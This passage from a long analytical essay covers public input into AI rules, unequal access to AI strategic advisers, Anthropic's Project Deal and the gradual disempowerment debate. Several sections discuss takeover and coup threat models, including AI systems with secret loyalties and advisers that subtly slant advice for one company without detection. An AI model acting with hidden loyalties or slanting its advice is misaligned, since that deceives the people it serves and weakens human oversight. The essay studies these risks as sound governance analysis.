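OpenAI returned to the subject in August 2025 to compare public preferences with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English. Each participant ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained the rankings, without reading the Model Spec. An OpenAI model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec.

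People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. The 80% is hard to interpret. If OpenAI counted pairs of responses, random guessing would produce 50% agreement. OpenAI also acknowledges that the model had already been trained on human preference data, which may explain some of the agreement, even where the Model Spec was vague.

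A researcher and an AI system separately looked for changes to the Model Spec that would bring it closer to participants' preferences. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the proposals, adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or practicality. They did not check the final wording with the participants. Even so, this is a fairly direct route from public input to the rules of a widely used product.

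### How the exercises compare

In the most recent exercise, held in November 2025, 503 people in India and the United States discussed AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, updated in March 2026, lists Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash, Microsoft and Stanford as partners. CIP also designed a round of the Global Dialogues to go with the forum.

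| Exercise | Who took part | Scope of the question | Binding force | Traceable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's grants, 2023–24 | Varied by team; some online samples were unusually optimistic about AI | Rules for AI behaviour, within the law | None | Prototypes and plans for a new OpenAI team |
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 American adults familiar with generative AI | Any principle that training could apply | The researchers trained a model on the result | A research model with measurably different behaviour |
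| Meta's forum, 2023 | 1,545 people in four countries | 38 proposals on chatbot behaviour | Advice | No AI rule named in Meta's overview |
| Taiwan's assembly, 2024 | 447 people, mostly graduates | How platforms should use AI against false information | Advice to the ministry | Talks with companies; possible influence on the anti-fraud law |
| Global Dialogues, 2025 | Over 6,000 or over 10,000 people, depending on the count | Use of AI, trust in it and hopes and fears about it | Advice | Use by companies and governments, according to CIP |
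| OpenAI's Model Spec study, 2025 | About 1,000 English readers in 19 countries | Responses to prompts that OpenAI chose | Advice, with internal review | Some changes to the Model Spec |
| Industry-wide forum, 2025 | 503 people in two countries | How people should use AI agents | Advice | Published results |

Participants had the most control over the outcome in the exercise that changed a research model, where a bad result would have done Anthropic little harm. In the studies more closely connected to a law or a commercial product, officials or staff kept the final decision.

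### Keeping pace with AI

In *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, CIP says it wants to bring public views into decisions "quickly" because companies are already releasing AI agents and so making many of the decisions by default. Collecting views can be quick. Taiwan's assembly took an afternoon, Meta's forum took a weekend, and the Global Dialogues run every other month.

The later stages take longer. Stanford published its report on Meta's October 2023 forum the following April. The length of task that AI can complete has recently doubled every four months, and at that rate it would more than double between the forum and the report. OpenAI was already running pilot studies of public input with around 1,000 people in February 2025, but it didn't announce the changes to its Model Spec until August and still had to put them into effect.

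A faster survey may achieve little if acting on the results takes most of the time. Suppose a company takes two months to collect opinions, one month to analyse them and nine months to decide what to do and retrain its model. If AI makes the first two stages instantaneous, the public still waits nine months. The company could save more time by promising to decide within three months.

Decision-makers' willingness to act matters even more. Taiwan's cabinet approved its anti-fraud package within seven weeks of the assembly, probably because it already wanted such a law. A company that doesn't want to change its rules can ignore a survey, however quickly it arrives. AI can plausibly find out what people think fast enough to keep pace, but there is little evidence that it makes reluctant decision-makers act sooner.

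People also need time to understand what they are judging. Huang and colleagues excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI, who presumably understood it least. Running surveys faster doesn't give people experience with a system released last week. Repeating surveys would help, especially with the same participants, as CIP planned to do in 2026. Surveying the same people again would also show whether opinions change from day to day or different samples just give different answers. The public seems to want AI policies revised regularly. In the Collective Dialogues sessions, an average of 85% of participants supported a clause saying that these policies should be updated as new issues arise.

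### Who chooses the questions

The sponsor of an exercise usually decides what people may discuss. OpenAI chose the prompts for its Model Spec study, and Meta chose the countries for its 2023 forum. A reader of CIP's annual review complained that tight control over topics, participants and procedure damages trust. As an alternative, he was promoting a permanent, unmoderated database where anyone could record any opinion.

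Organisers can reasonably defend giving participants example statements and briefing materials. When Huang and colleagues ran pilots without example statements, participants were often confused and made suggestions the exercise couldn't address. An outside committee can also limit the sponsor's influence by vetting the briefing materials, as one did for Meta's forum. In Collective Constitutional AI, participants could write their own statements, and these greatly outnumbered the researchers' examples.

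This reply addresses concerns about how organisers word the questions better than concerns about which questions they leave out. The main questions in the table are about how AI systems should behave or how people should use them. None is about whether a company should build a more capable model, how fast it should proceed or who should share in the profits. If a participant in Collective Constitutional AI had wanted slower development, that view could not have gone into the final constitution, because a model can't learn it as a rule for choosing responses. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover companies' organisational decisions and could distract people from them. An independent body could set part of the agenda, or participants could choose one of the questions, but a company would have to agree to hear answers it may not like.

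AI companies' tools and money also affect the process. OpenAI used its own model to compare public preferences with its rules, and notes that another model might have interpreted the rules differently. CIP, which tests AI models and surveys people about the companies that make them, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft Research and Mistral AI among its partners and Google's philanthropic arm among its funders. This doesn't show that the results are biased, but it gives the public good reason to want an independent check.

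OpenAI and Huang and colleagues both published their data, so a critic could repeat the analysis with a competitor's model and see whether the conclusions change. People can also do some of the steps themselves. The Collective Dialogues team found that the public still considered an AI-assisted process trustworthy if experts chose among AI-drafted clauses or if people held a final vote.

### Degrees of authority

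Even a fair process may achieve nothing if the sponsor can ignore the result. A sponsor could settle in advance how much authority participants will have:

1. *Advice.* The sponsor receives the results and owes nobody a response.
2. *Advice with a reply.* The sponsor must say by a fixed date what it will adopt, what it will reject and why.
3. *A default.* The result takes effect on a fixed date unless the sponsor publicly overrides it and gives reasons.
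4. *A binding decision.* A contract or a law prevents the sponsor from overriding the result.

Most of the exercises only produced advice. OpenAI came close to replying to the advice in its Model Spec study, because it discussed which proposals it had and had not adopted. However, it also said that it is less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy, especially platform-level rules, so the public would have the least influence over the rules that most restrict developers' and users' choices.

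OpenAI has good reasons not to promise more. Its participants judged individual responses without weighing one principle against another, and they could not see from a single conversation whether a permissive rule would let someone manipulate people on a large scale. A thousand English readers also have a weak claim to decide for everyone else. But these problems come mainly from the study's design. Participants who had heard from experts and discussed the trade-offs, as in Meta's forums, would have a stronger claim to decide.

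For now, the most promising option seems to be for a company to adopt the results of deliberation by default. It could still reject a dangerous proposal, but it would have to do so openly and explain why. It could start with rules where a mistake would be easy to reverse, such as how readily a chatbot volunteers an opinion. If the company kept overriding the results, critics and legislators would at least have a clear record to cite.

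Governments could also give public input more force without waiting for companies to volunteer. CIP wants public views to shape AI model release and purchasing decisions by 2027, and says India, Taiwan and Sri Lanka have already used its evaluations for oversight and procurement. A government could refuse to buy any model that fails tests based on its citizens' priorities. This would put pressure on companies that want the contract, but much less on those that can easily do without that country's business.

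## Unequal access to AI strategic advisers

A government that buys AI models also has to consider who has better ones. An *AI strategic adviser* is an AI system that recommends what a person or organisation should do to reach its goals when competing or cooperating with others. The minister in the earlier example wanted such advice about a licensing law for AI developers. A company that opposes the law might get better advice by using a more capable model that it hasn't released, or by running thousands of copies of a model, with one studying each legislator and others rehearsing the hearings. It might also use the same model as the minister but give it private data, such as safety records she has never seen.

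An army can force people to comply and a rich company can pay them to, but an AI strategic adviser only helps its owner choose among the options available, so a small country with a brilliant adviser is still limited by its small army. But good advice is much harder to detect than weapons or money. Governments can count one another's missiles, but when a company keeps getting its way, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is well advised, lucky or right.

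### From better advice to concentrated power

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, warns in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* that advanced AI could leave a handful of people making all the important decisions about the future. Her argument also covers wealth, automated armies and the replacement of workers. The part about advice comes to roughly this:

1. AI advisers become better than teams of human advisers.
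2. Some people have much better AI advisers than others.
3. Better advice wins money, votes and other resources.
4. Those resources buy still better advice.
5. Rivals cannot catch up.

AI may not become better than a good human team at strategy. It now forecasts about as well as the best people. The length of task it can complete is also growing rapidly, but that finding comes mostly from software work and is weak evidence of strategic skill. Hadshar also accepts that some abilities, such as persuasion, may have a low ceiling.

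Access to AI strategic advisers may be more equal than Hadshar fears. Companies make money by selling their models, and as long as they compete, the public keeps getting better ones. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Hadshar agreed that cheap AI tools should help everyone understand the world better. She still expected a large gap, because governments and big technology companies have far more data and the best models will belong to a company or a state.

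Better advice also helps less when luck or force decides the outcome. If a better adviser raises a company's chance of winning each contest from 50% to 55%, its rival still has a 45% chance of winning any one of them. Over 101 equally important contests, however, the better-advised company wins the majority about 84% of the time. Unequal advice should therefore matter most in trading, lobbying and litigation, where people make many similar decisions, and less in a single crisis or a war.

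Hadshar expects advantages to grow because AI makes it easier to turn money into insight. A billionaire who wants to investigate a hard question today has to find experts, who work at human speed and are difficult to coordinate. With AI, the billionaire could pay for more copies of an AI adviser. But each tenfold increase in spending buys a smaller improvement. If the quality of an adviser's plans follows a bell curve, the best of 10 plans is on average 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical one, the best of 100 is 2.5 better and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 better. The adviser also has to recognise the best plan, which is hard when nobody can check strategic advice against the truth.

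Whether rivals can catch up depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose they always get a model four months after the leader does. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, the leader's model can handle tasks twice as long as theirs. If AI begins to automate its own development and the doubling time falls to one month, the same delay lets the leader's model handle tasks sixteen times as long. A delay that does little harm today could therefore become decisive. But this acceleration may never happen, or may end soon enough for others to catch up. Several weaker rivals can also work together against a leader.

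Someone who gives each of the five steps a 70% chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion only about a 17% chance, which is still high for an outcome this bad. Unequal advice can also do harm without leading to permanent domination, since a country can lose badly in one negotiation even if its rival's advantage disappears the following year.

### Who has better advisers today

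Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) notes that AI developers use new models internally for months before releasing them to the public, and that employees can use versions with few safety restrictions. It warns that the delays could grow as models become more dangerous. Longer delays may be a sensible precaution against misuse, but they also give insiders a longer head start.

A few companies also dominate the hardware. Stead and Hobbs report in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. Few organisations can therefore run a million copies of a model, even one that anyone may use.

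Forecasting is less concentrated, because small companies have built some of the best systems. Astral Codex Ten reports a Metaculus finding that specialised scaffolds are worth about nine months of progress in general models, so a start-up's forecasting system should be about as accurate today as an ordinary chatbot will be in nine months. The estimate was itself about nine months old, and several people in the field thought it understated recent progress. Anyone can buy this advantage, and the blog's forecast about colds cost $8.

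Trading offers the most direct evidence that better forecasts can win resources. FutureSearch explains to customers that a trader who estimates probabilities more accurately than a prediction market makes money on average. Suppose a contract costs 40 cents and pays $1 if an event happens. If the true chance is 50%, the buyer makes an average profit of 10 cents per contract, or 25%, and the seller loses the same amount.

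Hürriyet Daily News reports that Theo Summer, a co-founder of the forecasting start-up Preseen, used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Someone making fair bets would have at most a 1 in 54,000 chance of multiplying their money that much. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain any one trader's success, but if a million people tried, as many as 18 might succeed by luck. South Park Commons, in a promotional profile of Preseen, says that Summer made the money before it was a company. The profile also says that Preseen's bot came first out of 164 in a Metaculus tournament last autumn, which makes skill a more likely explanation.

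However, the founder told Astral Codex Ten that he could not repeat the feat, which would have brought him about $200 billion. He said his AI had already made the easy profits on Kalshi and other traders now had similar systems. Trading also reveals some of the AI's advice, because buying a contract moves its public price towards the buyer's forecast. A politician who follows an AI system's campaign plan reveals much less.

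Hürriyet quotes Preseen's other founder, Veniamin Veselovsky, as saying that hedge funds are usually the quickest to buy such tools. He thinks ordinary investors who can't afford them may soon be unable to profit on prediction markets.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes what happened when both sides of a deal used AI agents and some people had better ones. In December 2025, Anthropic's model Claude spent less than ten minutes asking each of 69 company employees in San Francisco what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee then got a Claude agent with $100 to spend. For a week, the agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without consulting anyone.

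Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then its frontier model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Participants did not know about this difference. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and participants exchanged the goods after their agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

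| Measure | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance of selling an item | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The average price was about $20, so the better model was worth roughly an eighth of the price to a buyer or seller. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Haiku's users also missed deals that would have benefited their potential trading partners. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to sales or prices, although Anthropic notes that Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found that people's instructions do affect results.

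The people with the weaker model apparently did not notice their disadvantage. On a fairness scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants gave Haiku's deals an average of 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. They had seen the results of all four markets but did not know which models had taken part. People in a real market would see only one result, so they would probably find a disadvantage even harder to detect.

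Another comparison is less convincing because it included only 28 people. Each had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and 17 preferred their Opus results while 11 preferred their Haiku results. Anthropic found no significant preference, but at least 20 people would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be significant, so some of them may have noticed a difference between the models' results.

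The study also involved volunteers from an AI company trading cheap possessions with their colleagues. The models did not choose trading partners at random, and Anthropic acknowledges that Opus may have got better prices partly by finding better opportunities. The study is still useful evidence that when people's AI agents differ in ability, money can move from one person to another without either objecting. Nobody has shown that the same gap in ability would produce an advantage of similar size in treaty negotiations or a lawsuit.

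### Three cases of unequal advice

A president with a much better adviser than the legislature could find legal powers that nobody has used, choose the best moment to act and prepare an answer to every objection. The legislature can still refuse to pass a law or approve a budget, and refusing usually takes less skill than designing a plan. The legislature is more vulnerable when the president can act without its consent, because legislators then have to notice the danger and respond in time.

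In the 2023 Marginal Revolution post *AGI and the division of powers within government*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked who would get access to an AI strategic adviser if it were expensive or security rules restricted it. He wondered whether the president could claim the AI as a kind of weapon and deny it to others, and whether a rival candidate would have any access. If only sitting members of the House of Representatives could use it, they would gain an advantage over challengers. If every member could use it, some might pass on what they learned to foreign powers. Security agencies that controlled access could become more powerful than the politicians they serve.

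Cowen's questions are even harder to answer for parliamentary systems. If Britain gave the opposition equal access, somebody would have to decide which parties qualified, and people might start a small party just to use the AI. A coalition partner could demand access on the same terms as the governing party, and would lose it if it left the coalition. Cowen doesn't answer these questions, but he makes a good case for settling the rules before anyone knows which party will benefit.

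An AI company could have a larger advantage over its regulator, because it can use its newest model first and knows more about its own systems. Companies already pay for AI advice about regulation. According to Hürriyet, the start-up Mantic gives a large American company likely scenarios for new rules in the company's sector. Mantic has also worked for the British government, so regulators can buy such advice too.

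A regulator does not have to out-argue a company if the law puts the burden of proof on the company. The regulator can demand records and withhold permission until it has evidence that a system is safe. This protection weakens if the regulator depends on the company's AI to assess the evidence. In an article, Hadshar imagines a government council whose AI advisers all run on one company's technology and subtly favour that company in ways that less advanced models cannot detect.

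AI might reduce the inequality between poor and rich states when they negotiate with each other. The rich state can already afford large teams of lawyers and economists, so a cheap adviser makes less difference to it. The poor state may go from almost no expert advice to quite a lot. But advice will not make up for a weak bargaining position. Suppose a poor state and a state-owned mining company from a rich one can share 100 units of profit from a mine. Without a deal, the poor state would get 10, and the company would get 60 from another project. If each receives what it would have had without a deal plus half of the remaining 30, the poor state gets 25 and the company gets 75.

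An adviser that finds another bidder offering 30 would help the poor state much more than one that suggests clever arguments. The state could then refuse anything below 30, and the same equal split of what remains would give it 35. But its adviser may still depend on foreign chips and a foreign company, and the provider could withdraw the service or slant the advice during the negotiation.

### Exclusive access and coups

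Forethought treats exclusive access to advanced AI as one of three developments that could help a small group seize a country, along with AI systems that openly obey one leader and AI systems with secret loyalties. Its report is about AI that surpasses top human experts at tasks such as strategy, persuasion, cyberattacks and weapons design.

Access could narrow in two stages. First, rising costs, faster progress or a government takeover could reduce the number of leading AI projects. Then, within a project, senior executives or officials could reserve unrestricted use of the models for themselves, citing security, while AI replaces the researchers who would otherwise have used them. Outsiders might not know how capable those models were.

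A leader with such an adviser could use it to win elections, exploit gaps in the law and weaken checks on power while making each step look defensible. This would be more dangerous than having excellent human strategists because of the other risks Forethought describes. Even dictators now depend on soldiers and officials who can refuse to obey, and AI systems might remove that obstacle by replacing those people, which a brilliant plan alone can't do.

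Armed forces have usually been slow to adopt new technology, which may provide some protection. Hadshar replies that an army could suddenly rush to adopt AI during a crisis, before it has learned to check the systems properly. She also points out that a coup may need only a small part of the army if everyone else believes it has already succeeded. Armed forces therefore have a reason to use several independent AI advisers, so that nobody can mislead all the officers by controlling one system.

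### Wide access and misuse

| Remedy | What it would make more equal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous access for all branches of government and opposition parties | Advice within the state | Somebody has to decide who qualifies, and more users mean more leaks |
| Limits on internal use | The head start of a developer's own leaders | Those leaders may evade or abolish the limits |
| Public advisers | Advice for citizens, journalists and small organisations | Whoever runs the service could slant it |
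| Open weights, which let anyone download and run a model | Access to the model without anyone's permission | Nobody can recall the model or enforce its safeguards |

Giving every branch of government and every opposition party access on the same day would stop a president from using a model for months before anyone who might object. Each branch and party would also need to keep its questions private, since an opposition party won't ask how to defeat a bill if the government can read its logs. But Forethought wants developers to log and review the use of powerful AI, so that plotters can't use it unobserved. A court or an independent auditor could perhaps hold the logs and open them only when there is evidence of a serious crime.

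Limits on internal use could require several people to approve anyone's access to an unrestricted model, including the chief executive's. Forethought also wants companies to tell trusted outsiders who is using their most powerful systems and for what. A chief executive might cancel a company policy, but couldn't change a government contract alone. Hadshar acknowledges that too much government control is also risky, because measures that stop a company from seizing power can make it easier for officials to do so.

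A public adviser would reach people the other arrangements leave out. Hadshar particularly wants legislators, judges and investigative journalists to have excellent AI systems. A ministry that ran the service could cut off its critics, so an independent body would be safer. Open weights avoid this problem because people can run the model privately and nobody can withdraw it. But an organisation with a large data centre can still run far more copies than a newspaper. People can also remove the model's safeguards.

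Forethought proposes deciding how widely to share an AI system based on what it can do. Strategic advice should usually be available to the public, or at least to all political parties, auditors and foreign governments. People who protect critical systems should get hacking abilities first, and military abilities should stay restricted under the supervision of several government bodies. The distinction is sensible, but a single general model may have all these abilities. A company that provides the model as an online service can try to block dangerous requests while still giving strategic advice, but it can't do so reliably after publishing the weights.

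The risk of a leak grows with the number of organisations that have access. If each has an independent 2% chance per year of letting a dangerous model leak, the annual chance of at least one leak is about 10% with five organisations and 87% with a hundred. Sharing the model among five rival institutions already ends the monopoly, so the first few independent users provide most of the protection against a coup, while the danger of misuse keeps growing with each additional user. It therefore seems best to give a few rival institutions early access to the most capable models and everyone else a monitored service. Open weights make more sense for older models whose dangers people already understand.

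Some people might prefer not to share the best AI, because a sole developer would have less pressure to neglect safety and fewer people could misuse dangerous abilities. Hadshar accepts these advantages but notes that rivals could take greater risks in the race to become the sole developer.

### Public knowledge as a safeguard

Hadshar also argues that a well-informed public would be much harder to dominate. Her note, *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration*, took half an hour to write and deliberately presents the optimistic side. Control of information has played a large part in past coups and in the decline of democracies. If everyone correctly understood their own interests, a leader would struggle to get a majority of people to support losing their own power. Courts and legislatures respond to public opinion, so they would also be more willing to resist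 such a leader.

The tools could help even if only some people used them. Journalists could use automated analysis of public information to expose a plot, and a few important officials could use forecasts and scenarios to make better decisions. The tools might still work if governments and AI companies rejected other safeguards, because developers don't need a new law to build them.

Hadshar mentions exceptions. An executive might be powerful enough to ignore public opinion, or collude with powerful companies. The tools, including those for coordination, could also help plotters. Accurate information stops a coup only if the plotters are bluffing about their support. If most of the army backs them, that information may persuade the rest to join.

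Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar on the podcast, objected that almost nobody wants a tiny group to rule and that today's rich and powerful people have a lot to lose, so they should resist together. Another objection was that retired and unemployed people can vote, which suggests that people could keep political rights without economic power. Hadshar replied that events may move too fast, that other crises may distract people, and that those in charge may buy off potential opponents. These replies show how resistance could fail, but not that it probably would.

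Another reason for doubt, from Hadshar's article, is that people who want power may not trust AI enough to use it. Like the minister, a plotter cannot easily check whether strategic advice is sound or whether the adviser has aims of its own. Someone who would go to prison if the plan failed has good reason to hesitate. This distrust would offer less protection as AI became more reliable, and it offers little against a leader who can take small steps and stop whenever one goes wrong.

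## Whether the tools erode or preserve the human role in governance

A plotter who distrusts AI will at least go on making his own decisions, while a minister who trusts her adviser may gradually stop making hers. Whether she has then lost her role depends on what the role was. People use the phrase "the human role" for three different things:

- *Doing the work*: gathering the facts, drafting the law or running the meeting.
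- *Making the judgement*: deciding which option is best and what matters most.
- *Holding authority*: being able to refuse a proposal, reverse a decision, and remove whoever or whatever is responsible for it.

A tool can take over work without taking over authority. Ministers have always signed laws they didn't draft. Their civil servants do most of the work and much of the judging, but a minister can still send back a draft, ask parliament to repeal a law or replace an adviser.

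People need some judgement to exercise authority, because someone who can't tell a bad proposal from a good one has no reason to refuse either. Authority can also fade if it isn't used. Every British law still needs the monarch's assent, but no monarch has refused it since Queen Anne in 1708, and nobody now expects one to.

### Three hard cases

Suppose the minister has received 100 recommendations from her AI adviser in two years and followed every one. If the adviser is wrong 5% of the time, at least one recommendation was almost certainly wrong. If she would notice half of its errors, the chance of her never refusing is only 8%, so her record suggests that she has stopped checking. But if the adviser is wrong only 1% of the time, a minister who checks just as carefully has a 61% chance of never refusing. Nobody knows the adviser's error rate, so nobody can tell from her record alone whether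 her authority is real. Her staff could find out by mixing a few deliberately flawed recommendations with the real ones. If she catches most of them, her authority is real even though she hasn't been using it.

The minister may also catch an error and follow the advice anyway. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Carl Shulman argued that once everyone knows what an honest AI system advises, a politician who rejects the advice and fails will look much worse to voters. He meant this as a benefit, since politicians could cite the advice when they make bold and unpopular decisions. But it also makes rejecting the advice politically riskier. Suppose the minister gets 1 unit of blame if she follows the advice and fails, and 3 units if she rejects it and fails. The AI's plan has a 50% chance of failing, so she can expect 0.5 units of blame on average if she follows it. Her own plan would have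 to fail less than 17% of the time to bring her less blame than that. Even if she were sure that it would fail only 30% of the time, she could expect less blame for following the AI.

Suppose two governments brief their AI agents in the evening and have a finished treaty by morning. The officials made the most important judgements when they told the agents what they cared about, and they can still refuse to sign. Speed makes refusing easier, because they can ask for another version the next day, whereas rejecting a treaty after three years of talks wastes three years of work. Their authority is more at risk if the treaty runs to 600 pages and the other side expects a signature by noon. Having time to read the treaty and the right to withdraw from it later therefore matters more than who negotiated it.

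A citizens' assembly may adopt a statement written by an AI system. If the members supplied the opinions, criticised the drafts and voted on the result, they still made the judgement and could have refused the statement. But they usually can't remove the tool, because the organisers chose it. If every draft leaves out the same option, the members can reject them all, but that doesn't add the missing option. They would have more authority if they could submit their own drafts and vote to continue without the AI.

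### The argument for erosion

In all three cases, people still hold formal authority and the doubt is whether they can use it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that formal authority could lose its force across a whole society, without any AI system trying to seize power. They also discuss the economy and culture, but the part about government comes to roughly this:

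1. Institutions serve people partly because they need them.
2. AI removes the need.
3. Competition punishes those who keep humans in the process.
4. Formal authority then loses its force.

States need people to pay taxes, fight wars and run offices. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence pushed states to become more responsive to their citizens. "Rentier states", which live off oil or similar income, depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. This is reasonable evidence that dependence matters, but other things matter too. Norway was a democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. Strong institutions may survive after a state stops depending on its citizens, if people build them beforehand.

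The argument that AI removes the need for people assumes that AI will eventually do most work better than people can. If it does, the state could tax AI profits instead of wages and use automated surveillance and weapons instead of police officers and soldiers. Most of the tools for governance contribute little to this, since a forecasting system, for example, doesn't replace taxpayers. But a tool that drafts and applies rules may replace officials who could have objected to them, and such objections now help restrain governments.

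Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition would lead people to accept a smaller role in governance. A company that requires human approval for every decision will be slower than one that doesn't, and a government will worry about falling behind its rivals. They therefore expect laws that require human oversight to serve mostly as stopgaps. The higher the economic cost of such a law, the more reason people have to get around it. If only some countries accept that cost, the most powerful economies may end up in the countries where people have the least influence.

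In the final stage, people still vote and ministers still sign laws, but the ministers ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means. An oversight board can't follow the answers without another AI system to explain them. Protests achieve less because the state can predict them and no longer depends on the protesters' labor.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on one part of society to rescue another can create new problems. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for example, it would solve an economic problem but create a political one, because people would depend on the state at a time when it no longer depended on them.

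They support using such tools, and their proposals include AI delegates that faithfully represent people's interests, better forecasting, tools for collective bargaining, and faster and more representative democratic processes. They also want researchers to measure whether people are losing influence, for instance by tracking how complex laws have become, how much AI systems contribute to policy, and how far elections and other democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes.

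### Would everyone lose power?

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, makes the most detailed objection. It accepts that ordinary citizens might lose influence, but doubts that presidents and the heads of AI companies would, because they are few enough to coordinate. If AI is "aligned", meaning roughly that it does what the people in charge of it intend, they could also ask it whether they were about to lose control. The likelier result would be extreme concentration of power in their hands. The notes' guess is that a future in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either this concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

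The factor of ten is a guess, and even if the objection is right, it offers citizens little comfort, since it mostly affects who ends up ruling them. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a co-author of the paper responds to related replies, including the common one that aligned AI will solve the problem. He asks whom it will be aligned to, since a powerful company or a government will probably have built the most capable systems, and weaker AI will already have changed how that organisation works. This is a good answer for citizens, who don't control the systems, but it does less to explain why a president would let herself lose power after a clear warning.

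The notes also argue that handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. This is a strong argument for handing over work, and much of the judging, wherever AI does them better, but a much weaker one for handing over authority. People need to keep authority so that they can correct the AI if they were wrong about it, which they can't rule out in advance. Only a minority of people in the Collective Intelligence Project's surveys wanted AI to overrule officials.

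Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out resistance. These scenarios include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that holds it back, so people watch their own decline passively. In the past, many people fought back. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals who may be better placed to organise than the Luddites were. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. For example, the European Union's protections for workers may soften the shock, and the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies deploy AI.

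Resistance doesn't always work, and Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt but expect that a state with advanced AI could stop it. The disagreement is therefore largely about timing, because a strike works only while the employer still needs the strikers. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* suggests dealing with the problem as it emerges, when people will understand it better and have stronger AI to help, but that plan also requires them to act before they lose their leverage.

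In a reply to Kulveit's 2025 forum post on *Gradual Disempowerment*, Matthew Barnett questioned whether such disempowerment would be bad. Growth and new technology often reduce some group's relative power. The Industrial Revolution did this to the aristocracy, and few people regret it. But the aristocrats lost their privileges to other people and kept a vote like everyone else's. The comparison would be closer if AI systems had interests that mattered morally and if people kept some say alongside them.

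### The argument for preservation

People who are hopeful about these tools point out that most people can use little of their authority today. Voters have no time to read a budget, and ministers see only what their officials choose to show them. Shulman gave the COVID-19 pandemic, which he said cost more than $10 trillion, as an example of what honest AI advisers might change.

Local officials in Wuhan had reason to play down the COVID-19 outbreak because bad news could hurt their careers. Shulman thinks they might have reported it if they could have defended themselves by citing AI advice that their superiors trusted. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped others from testing for the virus while its own test was faulty and late. An AI adviser could have told the president that this was the obstacle to remove. It could also have predicted which regulators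 would delay the vaccine trials and estimated the harm the delay would do.

In these examples, AI strengthens leaders' authority by helping them learn what is happening without relying on their subordinates. That would have been useful during the pandemic. But Kulveit and colleagues count on those same subordinates to stall when a leader gives a terrible order, and a tool that helps leaders overcome stupid obstruction will also help them overcome brave resistance.

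Citizens would need advisers too. Forethought's *Strategic awareness tools design sketches* describes tools meant to give everyone instant access to professional-grade political analysis. Shulman imagines a voter asking an AI adviser to predict which party would leave her better off in four years, by standards she sets herself. Even if only 5% of voters chose this way and the rest split evenly, those 5% would decide whether the government won by 52.5% to 47.5% or lost by the same margin.

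AI advisers could also give decision-makers more time for questions of value. Forethought's "automated deep briefings" would work like an executive assistant, preparing the relevant facts for each decision. But a minister who saves time may be given more to decide. If she works 60 hours a week and makes 20 decisions, she has three hours for each, but only 18 minutes if the tools let her office prepare 200. Whether she gains any time to think depends on how her office uses the tools. Preparing a briefing also involves judgement, since whoever selects the relevant facts has partly chosen the answer.

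Another of Forethought's sketches, "reflection scaffolding", is meant to strengthen the user's own judgement. It would act as a Socratic coach that helps people handle tricky situations and understand themselves better. For example, it might ask the minister whether she would still oppose the licensing law if her own party had proposed it, and leave the conclusion to her. "Aligned recommender systems" would choose what to show people based on what they endorse in the long run instead of what keeps them clicking. If such tools worked, people would act more often on their considered views and less on habit or pressure. But a coach can still lead someone to an answer through its choice of questions, which may be harder to notice than a direct recommendation.

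Shulman shares Finnveden's worry that people will ask AI to shield them from unwelcome arguments. A regime might go further and use AI to maximize its officials' scores on a loyalty index. Shulman points out that Mikhail Gorbachev rose to the top of the Soviet system while thinking much of it was terrible. A regime that screened and trained its officials this way might never produce a leader like him. Shulman thinks AI will make public understanding either much better or much worse, and his best guess is much better.

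The argument for preservation addresses only part of the argument for erosion. Good AI advisers help people use the authority they have, such as a vote, but they don't make the state need its citizens. While the state still needs them, however, citizens could use better advice to secure rights and to set limits on AI-run institutions, both of which would be hard to remove later. Norway, similarly, had its institutions in place before it had oil. This is a reason to want these tools early, separate from the one about protective and dangerous capabilities.

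### What people do with AI advice

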